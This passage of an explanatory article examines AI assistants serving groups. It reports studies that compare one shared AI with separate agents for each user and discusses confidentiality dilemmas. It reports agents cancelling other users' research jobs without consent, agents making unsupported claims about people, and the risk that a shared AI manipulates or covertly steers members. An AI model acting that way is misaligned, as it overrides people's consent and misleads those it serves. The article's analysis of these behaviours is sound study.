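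- Between 4 and 16 researchers share a limited overnight budget for running AI jobs.
- Four programmers want to add their corrections to shared software before a deadline, but there is not enough time to test them all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic whose calendar is full, so someone with a routine appointment has to move.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

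The members' wishes conflicted, but compromises were possible. The table gives results for two of the models when separate AIs could message each other.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one shared AI | Opus 5: one AI each | Sonnet 5: one shared AI | Sonnet 5: one AI each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs: value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software: value of corrections added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
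| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and the other patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

For group orders and bookings, a shared AI honoured the member's request about twice as often as separate AIs did.

The separate AIs failed for different reasons in each setting. With 16 researchers instead of four, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. For group orders, an AI often placed the order before reading the others' messages. The member's request had almost always reached that AI, but in a third to a half of cases the AI had not read it yet.

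More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other (81.0 against 69.5 per cent), probably because they could still read shared patient notes. They also missed many patients for reasons other than a lack of information, often because they booked the patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment.

These results are good evidence that separate AIs can leave a group worse off even when each tries to help its own user. But no people took part, so nobody could notice that their AI had stopped communicating or talk to a colleague directly. The researchers also decided in advance which jobs were worth most, and scored the first two settings by total value. A shared AI was therefore better at reaching the largest total, which is only one of the three rules the friends might choose.

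For the research jobs, Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the benefits were spread, using the Jain index:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² ÷ [n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)],

where xᵢ is how much of what member i wanted they got. The index is 1 if everyone does equally well and 1/n if one person gets everything. If the friends' ratings stand for what they get, the coast scores 0.67, the city 0.83 and the mountains 1. Opus 5 spread the benefits more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did. Groups that give the same instructions to different models may therefore get different winners.

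### The power of a shared AI

A shared AI can also gain power over the group. Yang and colleagues point out that it may have more information than any single member, because several people confide in it privately. If it also allocates the budget, members cannot easily tell whether it treated them fairly. An error or hidden preference in the AI affects everyone at once, and anyone who manipulates it gains influence over the whole group. A member with her own AI can at least have it check the result for her.

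However, separate AIs give members only limited protection. In the research setting, agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or reduced other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a developer who looked only at total value could end up rewarding it.

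Groups may be able to get most of the benefit of a shared AI without giving it control. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to teams of Claude agents, while each user kept their own agent. In one version, only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only give advice. Both versions beat the teams without a lead at every group size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, both beat the single shared AI in groups of four and eight, though not in the largest groups.

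A clear rule sometimes made even a lead unnecessary. In the software setting, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priorities did about as well without a lead as with one, and better than a shared AI. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. Much of the shared AI's advantage therefore seems to come from clear priorities, which people can set themselves. The rules that worked differed between the settings, so one group could not simply copy another's.

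### When one member tells the AI a secret

OpenAI's new Model Spec has a rule for a simple case of confidentiality. A user who has mentioned in another chat that she is pregnant asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues and suggest a different restaurant, and ChatGPT should leave her pregnancy out of the message (Loupia, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information, in rules that users cannot override. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

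The colleagues in this example can choose a restaurant without knowing about the pregnancy. The case is harder when the secret is relevant to the group's decision. Suppose Petra gave the coast 0 because she has lost her job and cannot afford the trip. She has told only the AI, and Nora and Omar are about to book an expensive hotel there.

If the AI tells the others, they will probably choose something cheaper and might even offer to help. But it was Petra's news to share. People who have seen an AI pass on a secret will also stop confiding in it, so telling the others would help with this decision but make later ones worse.

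If the AI withholds the information, it keeps Petra's trust, but the others decide without an important fact, and she may have to borrow money or invent an excuse. Withholding it also becomes difficult if Omar asks the AI whether everyone can afford the coast. "Yes" would be a lie, which the constitution rules out even for kind reasons. If the AI normally answers such questions, "I can't say" would strongly hint that someone can't afford it. The AI needs a standard reply that it gives regardless of what it knows, for example that it doesn't speak for members about their finances and Omar should ask them.

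The AI might instead start recommending cheaper cities and give the weather as its reason. Petra would probably be grateful, but this would be manipulation, because Nora and Omar would not know why the AI had changed its advice.

The best default is to prompt Petra to speak. The prompt has to be private, because asking her in the group whether the coast is too expensive would give away most of the secret. The AI could ask whether she wants to mention the price and suggest that she write "I'd like to keep this under €150 each." The group needs to know her limit but not the reason for it. If she says no, the AI should respect that.

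An AI could avoid some of these situations by privately asking everyone for their maximum budget before anyone suggests a destination, and posting only the lowest figure. Because it asks everyone at the start, the question doesn't reveal that anyone has a tight budget. But in a group of three, Nora and Omar may still guess whose limit it is.

Disclosure is easier to defend if someone could get hurt. If Omar, who plans to drive everyone to the coast, privately tells the AI that he has been fainting, the AI should urge him to tell the others and refuse to help plan the drive. If he is about to set off anyway, the danger to his passengers outweighs his privacy. Even then, the AI could be wrong about what he meant, and an AI that reveals secrets will sometimes reveal things that are not true. In the group orders studied by Paliskara and colleagues, agents made unsupported claims about people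 in more than half of the runs with Claude models, according to an AI judge whose verdicts the researchers did not check against human ones.

### Three answers and where they fit

Serving whoever asks works well if the request mainly affects that person. If Omar wants a summary of the last hundred messages, the AI doesn't need Petra's permission. But a hotel booking commits everyone, and following the latest request favours the most persistent member and people who are comfortable giving orders to an AI in front of others.

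A group that disagrees has no single wish for an assistant to serve, so designers have to decide what is good for the group. The assistant in *GroupGPT* (2026) can adjust its tone and help resolve conflicts to "maintain group harmony". This may be welcome in a trivial quarrel. But if Petra objects to a trip to the coast, the quickest way to restore harmony is to get her to stop objecting, which would leave her paying for a trip she can't afford.

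The third answer is to serve whoever set up the space. It comes closest to the developers' existing rules, which rank the operator or developer above the user, and it makes clear who is responsible. A forum's moderators can decide that an AI must not discuss medical treatment, and members who dislike this can leave, but employees have less choice. The constitution lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against them, which should rule out a team assistant that secretly steers people towards whatever their manager prefers. Among friends, adding the AI to the chat doesn't entitle someone to a bigger say in where the group goes on holiday.

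Yang and colleagues recommend basing authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, which people can inspect and contest. They warn that an AI that simply defers to seniority could reinforce power inequalities.

A workable arrangement would combine the three answers. Whoever sets up the space sets limits that all members can see. Within those limits, the AI helps anyone who asks, as long as the result commits only the person asking or is easy for others to undo. If an action would commit other members, the AI asks them first and applies a rule they have chosen.

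Members should choose this rule before they see the ratings, because once the friends have seen the table, Nora and Omar have a reason to prefer a majority vote and Petra has a reason to prefer the largest total. If they have no rule, the AI can show them that the three methods lead to different destinations and let them argue about which method to use. This takes longer than letting the AI decide. The delay would be a nuisance for a lunch order but is reasonable for a holiday.
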